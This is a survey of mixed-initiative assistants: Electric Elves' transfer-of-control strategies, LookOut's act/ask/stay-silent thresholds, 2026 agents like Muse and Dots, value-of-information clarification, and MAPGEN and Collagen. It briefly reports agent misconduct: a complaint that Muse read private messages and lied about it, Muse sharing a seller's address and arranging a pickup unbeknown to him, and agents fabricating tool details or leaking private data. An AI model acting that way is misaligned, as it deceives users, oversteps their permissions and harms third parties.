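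| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 2 | Agent's decision worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| H(4)A | 3.4 | −4.6 |
| H(5)A | 3.3 | −3.9 |
| H(10)A | 1.8 | −2.6 |
| H | −10.0 | −10.0 |

A five-minute limit is almost ideal for the first decision but too short for the second. A ten-minute limit is right for the second but worse than not asking for the first. No fixed limit suits both, even though the same user answers both questions at the same speed.

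Even the best of these strategies has a negative expected utility for the risky decision, so the agent has good reason to postpone the meeting. Suppose that after ten minutes it postpones the meeting by ten minutes, which lowers utility by 1, and the penalty for waiting starts to build up again from zero. If the agent makes the decision itself after another ten minutes without a reply, the expected utility rises from −2.6 to −0.3. For the safer decision, a postponement after four minutes that also restarts the penalty from zero is worthwhile only if it lowers utility by less than about 1.4.

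Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every situation and that longer strategies aren't always better. An agent should take control back only once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide instead of the agent. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting rises at a steady rate, this comparison doesn't change over time, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when each additional minute of delay does more harm than the last, or when the user becomes less likely to reply as time passes.

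With estimates for the office, the model gave simply waiting for the user a value of −277 for a small meeting, even when the user was at a workstation. Having the agent decide alone was worth 14.8, and having it ask the user before taking over was worth 41.9. For a large meeting where the user was away from the department and had only a passive role, asking first brought no benefit, and postponing the meeting reduced the value from 14.6 to 7.7. The extreme penalty for waiting depends on an assumption that the harm from delay grows exponentially, so the ranking is more useful than the individual values.

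### A policy for every situation

The chance that a user would reply changed each time the user moved, so Friday couldn't commit to one strategy in advance. The researchers used Markov decision processes (MDPs) instead. An MDP lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm then calculates the best action for every situation, taking later steps into account.

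The MDP for a single meeting had 2,800 states, which combined facts such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce that its user would or wouldn't attend. The model rewarded getting the user's decision and having a successful meeting. It penalized changing the schedule, keeping attendees waiting and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box. The penalty for postponing the same meeting a fourth time was so large that Friday would effectively never do it.

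This addressed the four earlier failures. Friday asked before cancelling a meeting because a wrong cancellation carried a high penalty, and it looked ahead, so it chose one long delay instead of dozens of short ones. When its own judgment was poor, it could postpone the meeting to give the user more time. Its designers put the penalties into the model, so Friday no longer had to learn them from examples, much as STEAM's developers had supplied the penalties for sending messages.

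The researchers then varied the penalties and counted the states in which the resulting policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for postponing a meeting rose, Friday at first asked more often and then less often. When the penalty is small, a mistaken postponement does little harm, so Friday can move the meeting without asking. When the penalty is very large, Friday can rule out postponing, and it announces that the user won't attend. The user's judgment is most useful between these extremes.

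The same pattern appeared when the attendees' time became more valuable, but for a less reassuring reason. At the high end, Friday's decisions were poor, and it acted alone only because the team couldn't wait for a reply. This case shows that an agent shouldn't always ask more as the stakes rise, and that asking less doesn't necessarily mean it is competent. The counts don't show how often Friday asked in practice, because they weight all states equally, even those that never occur.

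To test whether complex strategies were useful outside this office, Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer-of-control action. When waiting did almost no harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the agent usually gave that party a short time to decide and then took over. Longer strategies were most useful between these two extremes.

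An MDP turned out to be unnecessary for choosing speakers. The research meetings were alike and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so the same strategy was right every time. The researchers replaced the general code with three lines that waited for the human team leader and then assigned the speaker automatically. In a comparison using logs from three auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times. One auction had 25% of its available time left under the MDP and 26% under the three-line version. So a builder can use this theory without running an MDP if the downsides of each option and the reply times don't vary much between decisions.

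### Rules that users could fix

Even with a better method for calculating when to ask, users wanted a say in Friday's decisions. They knew things about themselves that were missing from the model, such as that they always answered when they were in their office, but they couldn't be expected to express this as probabilities and rewards. The researchers gave them a tool for writing constraints. Some users prohibited their Friday assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask in certain situations, such as five minutes before a meeting if the other attendees had already received information about the user's attendance.

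The system put these constraints ahead of any expected benefit. Before calculating a policy, it removed the forbidden actions and then any earlier action that might lead to a situation where every option was forbidden. Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy would never break a constraint if it was possible to satisfy them all. The proof applies only to the model, so the guarantee might not hold if Friday was wrong about where its user was. But users could at least rely on a constraint to stay as they had set it, unlike the learned rules in the first design.

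Constraints could not replace the calculation, because they still left Friday with many choices. The researchers combined ten constraints from all the users and applied them to one meeting, which ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states and lowered the average number of options in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. No single user was able or willing to provide that many constraints.

### What the office gained and gave up

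Over the seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings canceled because of travel. For most users, Friday made at least half of the delays on its own. It also assigned the speaker automatically in five of seven auctions. A person chose the other two speakers because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

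The group exchanged very few emails about late meetings during this time. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, and its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging for a system in constant use, but the users included the people who had built it. The researchers also didn't measure how much time the assistants saved or compare the group with a similar one that had no assistants, and the number of delays doesn't show whether the delays were right.

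The assistants caused problems that the model did not include. Users felt they had less privacy because their agents tracked them and posted their locations on a web page, though colleagues found the page convenient because it saved them from searching the building. Users also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch.

The auctions disclosed subtler information. Scerri and colleagues describe an auction display where users could see that a researcher's Friday had bid that he was able but unwilling to give the presentation. A person might say that it was a busy week, but the agent's accurate bid removed that polite way of declining. Automatic assignment could also break an unwritten rule about fairness by choosing the same person week after week, which is one reason the team leader could intervene.

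Some users began to arrive a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. This may have made them more punctual, but they were changing their behavior to suit a program that was supposed to accommodate them. Nothing in the model's reward would have penalized this.

### Personal agents in 2026

Today's personal agents do many of the Elves' jobs for far more people. Meta revealed Muse on September 8, 2026. According to Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026), Muse can also send emails and plan trips. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that it can call customer service on a user's behalf. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, and *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Their tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots,"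 OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

Users of Dots can set Custom Rules that determine in advance what their agent may do alone, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). OpenAI has rediscovered the Elves' constraints, including the idea that something other than the agent's own judgment should enforce them. For other actions, the Dot asks the user first. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, for example, need the user's approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

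An approval requirement protects the user from a bad decision, but it doesn't help when the user fails to answer, which was the Elves' original problem. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In the Elves' notation, this is H. If the store's deadline passes while the user is on a long flight, the user loses $300 because the Dot waited for approval of a request that would probably have done no harm.

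A transfer-of-control strategy would treat the refund differently from a purchase. Since nearly everyone would approve the refund, the agent's decision is worth almost as much as the user's. The Dot could ask the user immediately and, if it gets no answer, submit the request shortly before the deadline. For an expensive purchase that the user can't return, it might be better to let the offer expire. An approval requirement alone can't express this difference, because it specifies who decides but not what should happen if that person doesn't answer. The refund example suggests that timed strategies, though ignored, would still suit LLM agents.

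OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, now discontinued, also paused for confirmation when necessary. A pause is reasonable when only the user is waiting. It causes more trouble when an agent is rearranging shifts for a volunteer event, another of OpenAI's examples for Dots, because the volunteers need to know when to turn up. The Elves faced the same situation with meetings.

One early incident with Muse involved someone outside the conversation in this way. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports a user's account of letting Muse handle the sale of an item on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared the user's address and arranged a pickup. The user learned of this only after the buyer had come to his building and waited. He then told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

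It is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. A Meta employee said that the company was investigating and that, in similar past reports, Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. But the account would be troubling even if the seller had approved something earlier, since he evidently didn't realize that a stranger was on the way. People can easily give permission to sell an item without thinking about each step of the sale. Muse could have used the equivalent of a D action by telling the buyer that the seller would confirm a time later. This would have caused little inconvenience and left the risky decision to the seller, who had to open the door. His new instruction resembles the constraints that the Elves' users asked for. Like some of those users, he gave it after seeing what the agent would do without one.

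### What personal agents tell other people

The Elves mostly shared information within one research group, where people knew each other and knew about the system. A personal LLM agent deals with strangers, and it may also hold information about people who never agreed to use it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that data from Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory of its users' friends, family and contacts. The article describes a risk in the design and doesn't establish that Muse has misused such data. There are also complaints about particular cases, such as a writer's claim, published by TechRadar, that Muse had read private messages without permission and then lied about what it was doing.

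Controlled tests are better evidence than individual complaints. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues gave language models simulated tasks, such as writing a message for a user, along with access to private information that the recipient shouldn't see. GPT-4 revealed sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Both models are several generations old, so these figures aren't estimates for Dots or Muse. The models in the study did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be appropriate, which is a good reason to test what an agent actually sends as well as how it answers questions about privacy.

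The Elves' web page published people's locations by design, so its designers could have fixed the problem by removing the page or limiting who could see it. But an LLM agent writes each message anew, and any of them can include a private detail. A harness can check each message for a home address or card number before sending it, but it would be harder to detect that an excuse for missing a meeting reveals a medical appointment.

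### Understanding a request and knowing what a mistake costs

Language models have largely removed one of the Elves' limitations, their rigid way of communicating with people. Friday used dialog boxes with a fixed set of options, and a user who wanted to protect lunchtime had to specify the time of the meeting in a special tool. Muse's users can instruct it in ordinary sentences, and it can negotiate with a buyer who has never heard of it. Builders no longer need hand-built dialog boxes to find out what a user wants, or a constraint tool to write rules down, but they still need something to enforce a rule after the model has interpreted it.

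A language model also has general knowledge that Friday lacked. Without any training examples from the office, it will probably treat canceling on a division director as more serious than moving a chat between colleagues. But it may lack facts about the people involved, such as that the director has already rescheduled twice, or that the user would rather lose a sale than give out an address. These facts determine how much harm a mistake does, and often nobody has written them down.

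The chance of a reply is now the easiest of the model's four quantities to estimate. A harness can record how long a user takes to answer at different times of day and on different devices. It should also account for questions already waiting, since Scerri and colleagues expected that a user handed many decisions at once would be less likely to answer any of them promptly. The cost of waiting is sometimes known too, as when a store sets a deadline for refunds.

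The agent has to rely mainly on the user to judge how bad a mistake would be, and few people could express that as a number. When they first allow a type of action, they could more easily say what the agent should do if it can't reach them in time: go ahead, ask for an extension, or let the opportunity pass.

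## LookOut: when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent

The Electric Elves dealt with decisions that somebody had to make, such as whether to delay a meeting. LookOut, Microsoft's calendar assistant, often had no clear sign whether its user wanted any help. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) uses LookOut to show how a program can weigh the benefit of welcome help against the harm of an unwanted interruption.

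### Delegation or direct control

At the time, researchers disagreed about whether such assistants were a good idea. Shneiderman and Maes debated this at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Ben Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result immediately and can reverse it. In his FilmFinder, users moved sliders to filter a display of 1,500 films. He wanted software to be predictable so that people would take responsibility for what they did with it.

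Pattie Maes replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate some of it. Her group at MIT had built agents that traded second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end of two months.

Maes and Shneiderman each conceded something. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and that agents complement a good interface. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to programs that adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, while the controls stay predictable. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had worked on problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. But neither offered a way to decide how much risk of a mistake is acceptable for a given amount of help.

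### How LookOut handled a message

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time and opened a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. At lower probabilities it asked first, and at the lowest it did nothing. The user could always start LookOut by clicking an icon.

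Five of Horvitz's twelve principles bear directly on this choice:

- treat the user's goals as uncertain, and weigh the likely costs and benefits before acting;
- ask about important uncertainties, but count the bother of a needless question;
- consider what the user is paying attention to, and wait if help would be less distracting later;
- make wrong guesses easy to dismiss;
- when unsure, do less but do it correctly.

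When LookOut couldn't find a definite time in a message, it followed the last principle by opening the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and leaving the rest to the user. If the user ignored a question, LookOut's optional animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut waited longer for an answer when the probability was higher, or when it heard the user say "hmmm".

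LookOut timed its actions using data on how long people read a message before turning to their calendars. Reading time rose with the length of the message and then leveled off, so LookOut waited longer for long messages.

### Deriving the thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment made. LookOut needs a utility, a measure of how good the result is for the user, for each combination of its own choice and the user's wish. Here is an illustrative set:

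| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking is worth less than acting when the user wants the appointment, because the question takes time. It does much less harm than acting when the user doesn't. Weighting each utility by its probability gives:

acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

asking: 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*

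doing nothing: 0.4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

Asking becomes better than silence where 0.7 + 0.1*p* = 1 − 0.6*p*, at *p* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Acting becomes better than asking where *p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, at *p* = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The assistant should stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above that. It might score "We must catch up some time" at 0.3 and stay silent, but score "Lunch on Thursday at noon?" at 0.9 and draft an appointment.

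If asking weren't possible, a single threshold would separate silence from action:

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*H* is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, compared with doing nothing, and *B* is the benefit of acting when the user does. In the example, *H* is 1 and *B* is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.625.

The thresholds should change with the situation. When the user is concentrating on something else, a needless question and an unwanted appointment window both do more harm, so both utilities should fall. If only the utility of a needless question falls, to 0.5, the assistant asks when *p* is between 0.56 and 0.71. It then acts without asking when *p* is 0.75, where it would previously have asked, and a busy user wouldn't want that. If the utility of an unwanted window also falls, from 0 to −0.5, the assistant doesn't act alone until *p* reaches 0.83.

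LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change them, or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly.

### Little evidence, and a famous failure

Shneiderman had ended the debate by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. Horvitz's paper contains few such data. It reports timing data from "several users", but gives no accuracy figure for the classifier and doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut. The derivation is sound, but the paper doesn't show that LookOut saved anyone time.

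Microsoft had meanwhile released a much better-known assistant, the Office Assistant of Office 97. Nicknamed Clippy after its default character, a paperclip, it became a standing joke about unwanted help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes the research behind it. The project's prototype for Excel watched for signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus followed by a pause. It estimated which of about 40 problems the user had and how likely the user was to welcome help. It offered help only when that likelihood exceeded a threshold the user had set with a slider.

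The Office team used a version of this reasoning to interpret requests for help, but left out the part that decided when to offer help unasked. Horvitz writes in the online history *Lumiere Project* that fairly simple rules triggered the tips instead, and that the researchers worried the tips would distract people. The Office Assistant didn't use thresholds based on expected utility, so its failure doesn't show whether they work.

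In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, is more critical of the research. He recalls that Office had too many commands for the AI of the time to judge adequately when to step in, and he resents a researcher's later complaint that the product used too little of the technology. Both men have a reputation to defend. Sinofsky's example of a specific mistake is more informative than their quarrel. When a user typed "Dear" and a name, the Assistant offered help with writing a letter.

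That guess about the task was almost certainly right. But many people who are writing a letter don't want help with it, and accepting the offer opened a complicated series of options. In LookOut's calculation, *p* has to be the probability that the user wants the service. An assistant that instead uses the probability that it has recognized the task will interrupt far too often, even if it recognizes tasks well.

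The character caused some of the dislike. Swartz's Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that an assistant's label, appearance and manners all affected how people responded to it. Better thresholds wouldn't have stopped people from finding the character irritating to look at.

An early Lumière study gives a better reason for caution about the theory. Experts in another room watched people use Excel and typed advice to them. The experts were usually unsure what a user was trying to do, and their bad advice did harm because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. This convinced the experts that they had guessed right, so they sent more of it. If experts find *p* this hard to estimate, precise thresholds can't correct for their errors.

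### Too few questions and too much help

Language models have made LookOut's special parser obsolete because they can understand "grab lunch later in the week" without it. But scheduling still seems difficult. *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), a review of an agent that Microsoft introduced in April 2026, reports that the agent had trouble arranging meetings.

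In most tests, LLM agents ask too little before acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes several of these tests. In one, ten models consistently asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations got longer. In another, agents that lacked a detail they needed for a tool call tended to make one up. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the likely cause is that developers train models mainly to answer questions and not to judge when they need to ask one.

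When nobody has asked for help, models tend to offer too much. *HALO* (2026) tested ten models in ten everyday domains. At each checkpoint, a model saw the events so far, could look up more evidence, and then either intervened once or did nothing. Help that came too early or went too far accounted for 61.2% of the rejected responses, though this figure doesn't measure how often the models failed.

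*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found the same tendency in tutoring. Models playing the teacher watched a simulated student work through a problem and chose when to step in. The models intervened earlier and more often than people did, and usually gave the student the solution.

An assistant whose threshold for acting is too low would both ask too little and help too much, because it would act when it should have asked and also when it should have stayed silent. This is only a plausible reading of the studies, since they used different tasks.

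More reasoning doesn't reliably help a model decide whether to step in. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses data from real computer users, gives the example of a user with several browser tabs open, including one about Google's Gemini. A model that answered immediately concluded, correctly, that the user needed no help. When prompted to reason step by step, it speculated about what the user might be researching, guessed that they might be having difficulty, and offered help.

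Some recent evidence also supports LookOut's attention to timing. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study of 18 users. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate (such as after they had expressed frustration) as at moments they considered inappropriate (such as the middle of a task). Timing explained 40% of the variation in acceptance. Since the users judged which moments were appropriate, their opinion of a suggestion may have influenced their opinion of its timing.

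### What a question is worth

LookOut's designers had to assign a utility to asking. Two groups have since had LLM agents calculate it from what the answer might change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model list the things a user might want and give each a probability. For each possible question, the model predicts the answers and revises its probabilities after each one. The value of a question *q* is

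VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, *b* is the agent's current set of probabilities, *b*ᵧ is the revised set, and *V* is the expected utility of the best action given those probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value, provided that this exceeds the cost of asking.

The LookOut example fits this formula. At *p* = 0.6, the best choice without asking is silence, with an expected utility of 0.64. A truthful answer would let the assistant do the right thing in either case, for a utility of 1, so the information is worth 0.36. The utilities in the table imply that asking lowers utility by 0.2 if the user wants the appointment and 0.3 if not, or 0.24 on average. Asking therefore raises expected utility by 0.12.

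Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, or kept asking until their stated confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the thresholds by hand for each task. In the guessing and diagnosis tasks combined, when questions carried a small penalty, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the agent with the best threshold.

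*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, REVOIR, and tests it on household tasks where the agent had to discover a person's preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked, so its advantage can't come simply from gathering more information.

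REVOIR also accounts for corrections after the agent has acted. When a simulated user could correct a wrong answer with little effort, asking first often brought no benefit under this method. LookOut's editable draft appointments relied on the same idea, but it doesn't apply to an email the agent has already sent.

Builders have rediscovered value-of-information calculations, which Horvitz and colleagues tried in the early days of Lumière. Both new methods take the principle from 1960s decision theory. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) offers a related explanation of how people choose between acting and asking, based on how much they expect to regret acting without asking.

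Some other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. This can waste the user's time. If only one seat is left on a flight, asking whether the traveler prefers the window or the aisle would reduce uncertainty without changing the booking.

Long tasks add a reason to ask early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends handing a decision to an expert when the agent's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Asking helps most before the agent has committed itself, and the benefit may shrink as side effects accumulate. If a coding agent asks which database to use only after editing thirty files, most of the harm from a wrong choice has already been done. LookOut could wait for a convenient moment because nothing depended on its work in the meantime, while the Elves also had to consider harm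 to other people. An LLM agent may have to choose between interrupting the user at a bad moment and asking late in the task, and neither of the new methods includes a model of the user's attention.

### Can a stated confidence serve as the probability?

LookOut got its probabilities from a classifier trained on labeled messages, whereas an LLM can simply generate a number. Its numbers are well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where it gives a probability of 80%.

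The thresholds determine how accurate the assistant's probabilities need to be. If the model's estimate is 0.7 and the true probability is 0.5, the error does no harm, because the assistant should ask in either case. If the estimate is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, the assistant acts, with an expected utility of 0.6, although asking would have yielded 0.76. If the estimate is still 0.9 but the true probability is 0.3, acting yields 0.3 and staying silent would have yielded 0.82. Rough probabilities are therefore good enough unless overconfidence pushes the estimate across a threshold, and LLMs' habit of inventing missing details suggests that this happens.

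Stated confidence can still be useful even though confidence thresholds did poorly in Dong and colleagues' experiments, because their own method also relies on probabilities that the model states. A confidence threshold would need tuning for each task even if the confidence were perfect, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, so it justified more questions. The results suggest that stated probabilities are good enough for choosing from a short list of interpretations, but they don't establish that it's safe to act on a model's stated confidence of 95% when a mistake can't be undone.

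A harness could check stated probabilities by recording each one with what the user turned out to want. LookOut similarly saved messages as new training examples according to whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading them. The record would grow quickly for appointments but very slowly for rare, serious decisions, just as the Elves' training examples accumulated slowly. Builders could also mislead themselves, as the Excel experts did, if the harness records a user who merely goes along with a suggestion as having wanted it.

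### Where the utilities would come from

In the experiments, the researchers supplied the utilities. Dong and colleagues assigned a utility of 1 to a correct animal and 10 to a correct diagnosis, with a fixed penalty for each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalties and have a language model estimate how well each action would serve each possible intention. Both tested their agents in simulated interactions, so neither study measured how much a question annoys a real person.

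The slider in Lumière, which ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", is more realistic than a table of six utilities. But a single slider can't express that someone welcomes questions about money and hates questions about file names. A product would need a default for each type of action, a slider to adjust those defaults, and a separate rule for actions so risky that they always require permission.

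A control that users can see and set may work better than having them describe their wishes in ordinary language. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners try to correct a model's ratings of items such as résumés and essays through chat. Some didn't know how to phrase the change they wanted, and others found that the results shifted unpredictably. One wanted a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5. The researchers then built an interface in which people can edit criteria and rules directly or ask a chat assistant to do it. Rating essays isn't the same as managing interruptions, but Shneiderman made the same complaint about agents in 1997, and the interface combines his approach with Maes's, much as Horvitz recommended.

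### Training a model to ask

If a model could learn to ask at the right moments, it would not need to calculate whether to ask. A trained model asks or acts directly, without the many extra calls that explicit methods use to propose interpretations, simulate answers and score actions before each decision.

The explicit calculation has done better so far, but the evidence is thin. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested only one fine-tuned model, on one benchmark with simulated users, and a better training method might close the gap. General improvements in reasoning may not close it, since reasoning models without the calculation asked for fewer clarifications in the same study as their reasoning effort increased, and they were worse than REVOIR at judging whether another question would help.

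A more lasting difference is that training usually builds in one assumption about how much a question bothers people. That is acceptable when the stakes hardly change, as when the Elves chose speakers with three lines of code. But an assistant can be right to ask about a request when the user is at a desk and right to stay silent about the same request when the user is driving. With an explicit calculation, a harness can change the penalty for asking without retraining the model. Training could still improve the inputs to that calculation, by teaching the model to propose useful questions and to state probabilities that match how often it is right.

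## MAPGEN, Collagen and agents that plan with their users

LookOut needed its user's judgment on one appointment at a time. A program that plans a whole day's work has a harder task, because moving one activity can make another impossible and someone has to understand the finished plan well enough to defend it. NASA relied on such a program from January 2004, when the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars.

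### A day's work on Mars

Mission staff wrote a new plan for each rover every Martian day. Once the rover's latest data arrived, they had 19.5 hours for everything from studying it to sending the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover had resources for, so that none of its capacity would go unused. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner then fitted in as many observations as possible alongside engineering work, without breaking safety rules.

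The tool for this was MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe building it around an existing editor that could simulate a plan and point out broken rules but could not fix the violations. They added a reasoning engine, EUROPA, to fix them.

EUROPA stored a plan as a constraint network. The start and end of every activity are variables, and each constraint limits the time between two of them:

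*a* ≤ *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ *b*

Some limits came from a model of the rover. Scientists entered others each day, such as a gap of at least 30 minutes between measurements of the atmosphere. A ban on moving the arm during a drive can't be written as a single limit of this kind, because the arm can move either before or after the drive. The planner had to choose one order and add it as a further limit.

In an invented example, a camera heater can't start before 8:00 and must run for 25 minutes before a 20-minute picture. A one-hour drive must follow the picture and end by 10:30. The drive must therefore start by 9:30, and the picture must start between 8:25 and 9:10. MAPGEN would let the user drag the picture's start time anywhere in that range, and would shift the heater and the drive to match. If a scientist then asks for a one-hour spectrometer reading between the picture and the drive, the four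 activities need 165 minutes, but only 150 are available. EUROPA could detect a contradiction like this with a standard shortest-path algorithm, without trying out schedules one by one.

### Why staff rarely let it plan everything

MAPGEN offered three degrees of automation:

| Command | The user chooses | The program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Which observations to include, and when |
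| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add | Their times |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | The nearest time that works |

The fully automatic command produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, but staff rarely used it. The Tactical Activity Planner had to present each plan at an approval meeting, answer criticism from scientists and engineers, and sign off on it. A plan generated all at once had no structure that a person could easily follow or explain. It also left out whatever the developers could not encode, such as which cuts would hurt the scientists least or how hard the plan would be to turn into commands.

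Most users added a few observations at a time instead. The final plan was similar, but they understood each addition as it went in and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment. They could also remove activities, or briefly suspend the planner's ordering decisions to swap two activities.

Working in small steps is practical only if the program leaves the rest of the plan alone. MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, which recorded each activity's previous time, and chose new times as close to it as the constraints allowed. Users could also sketch a rough plan that broke some rules and have the program turn it into a similar but valid one. To respond quickly, MAPGEN stopped trying to place an activity once the effort exceeded a limit set by the activity's priority, so it could reject an observation that would have fitted.

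Bresina and colleagues give no figures for time saved or science gained. The better evidence for MAPGEN's value is that a mission with a great deal to lose kept using it. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that MAPGEN was still producing plans after more than two years, and that lessons from it had influenced the design of a planning system for the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

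### Reasons when a plan fails

The developers' clearest lesson was that users needed explanations, above all when the planner could not do what they wanted. MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other. In the invented example, this set contains six constraints (the earliest start, the four durations and the deadline). In real planning it could contain hundreds, because it included the planner's own arbitrary ordering decisions and the small parts of each activity. During planning, only the developers used these explanations, for debugging. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to group related constraints, which typically cut an explanation to a tenth of its length.

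Users also wanted things that a network of strict limits could not express. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not ask for it to be as near noon as possible. Users wanted to lock part of a plan, work for a while with a plan that broke a rule, and ask what they would have to give up to drive further.

Language models are well suited to writing the missing explanations. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes having a rigorous method plan a Moon rover's route and a language model explain the result to people who don't know how the planner works. Such explanations would have suited the approval meetings well. But a model can also produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the planner's decision. An explanation of why an activity doesn't fit should therefore start from the conflicting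 constraints, which a planner like EUROPA can supply.

### Collagen: knowing what remains to be settled

MAPGEN's users mostly selected and dragged things, and the program never asked them for help. Collagen, which Charles Rich and Candace Sidner built in the late 1990s, focused on conversation between a user and an agent, which it treated as a partly completed SharedPlan. Anything the two had not yet agreed on gave one of them something useful to say or do next.

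A developer first supplied recipes for reaching each goal in an application. While the user and agent worked, Collagen maintained a tree of goals and steps, and a stack of the goals under discussion with the current one on top. Each time either of them spoke or used the application, it checked whether the event contributed to the current goal in one of these ways:

- it achieved the goal or carried out one of its steps;
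- it chose the recipe;
- it settled who would do something;
- it supplied a missing detail.

If the event did none of these, Collagen looked for another goal that the event might serve. It put an interruption on top of the stack and returned to the earlier goal when the interruption ended.

Suppose a user and an agent arranging a flight have agreed to choose a route, then a date, then a flight, and the user has just clicked on Boston and Chicago. The plan tree now shows that the route step is finished, the date step has no date, and nobody has taken on the flight step. From these gaps, Collagen could list what the agent might do next, such as ask for the date or offer to search for flights. It could also give the user a menu of sensible replies, which early prototypes needed because they did not process free English.

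In 1999, Rich and Sidner, with Neal Lesh, added plan recognition to Collagen, which let the agent infer from a user's actions what the user was trying to do. Recognizing plans is normally very slow because one action can belong to many plans, but Collagen could search only the plans that fitted the current goal, and ask the user when it was still unsure. The researchers showed that plan recognition reduced how much users had to tell the agent, but not whether it helped users plan better.

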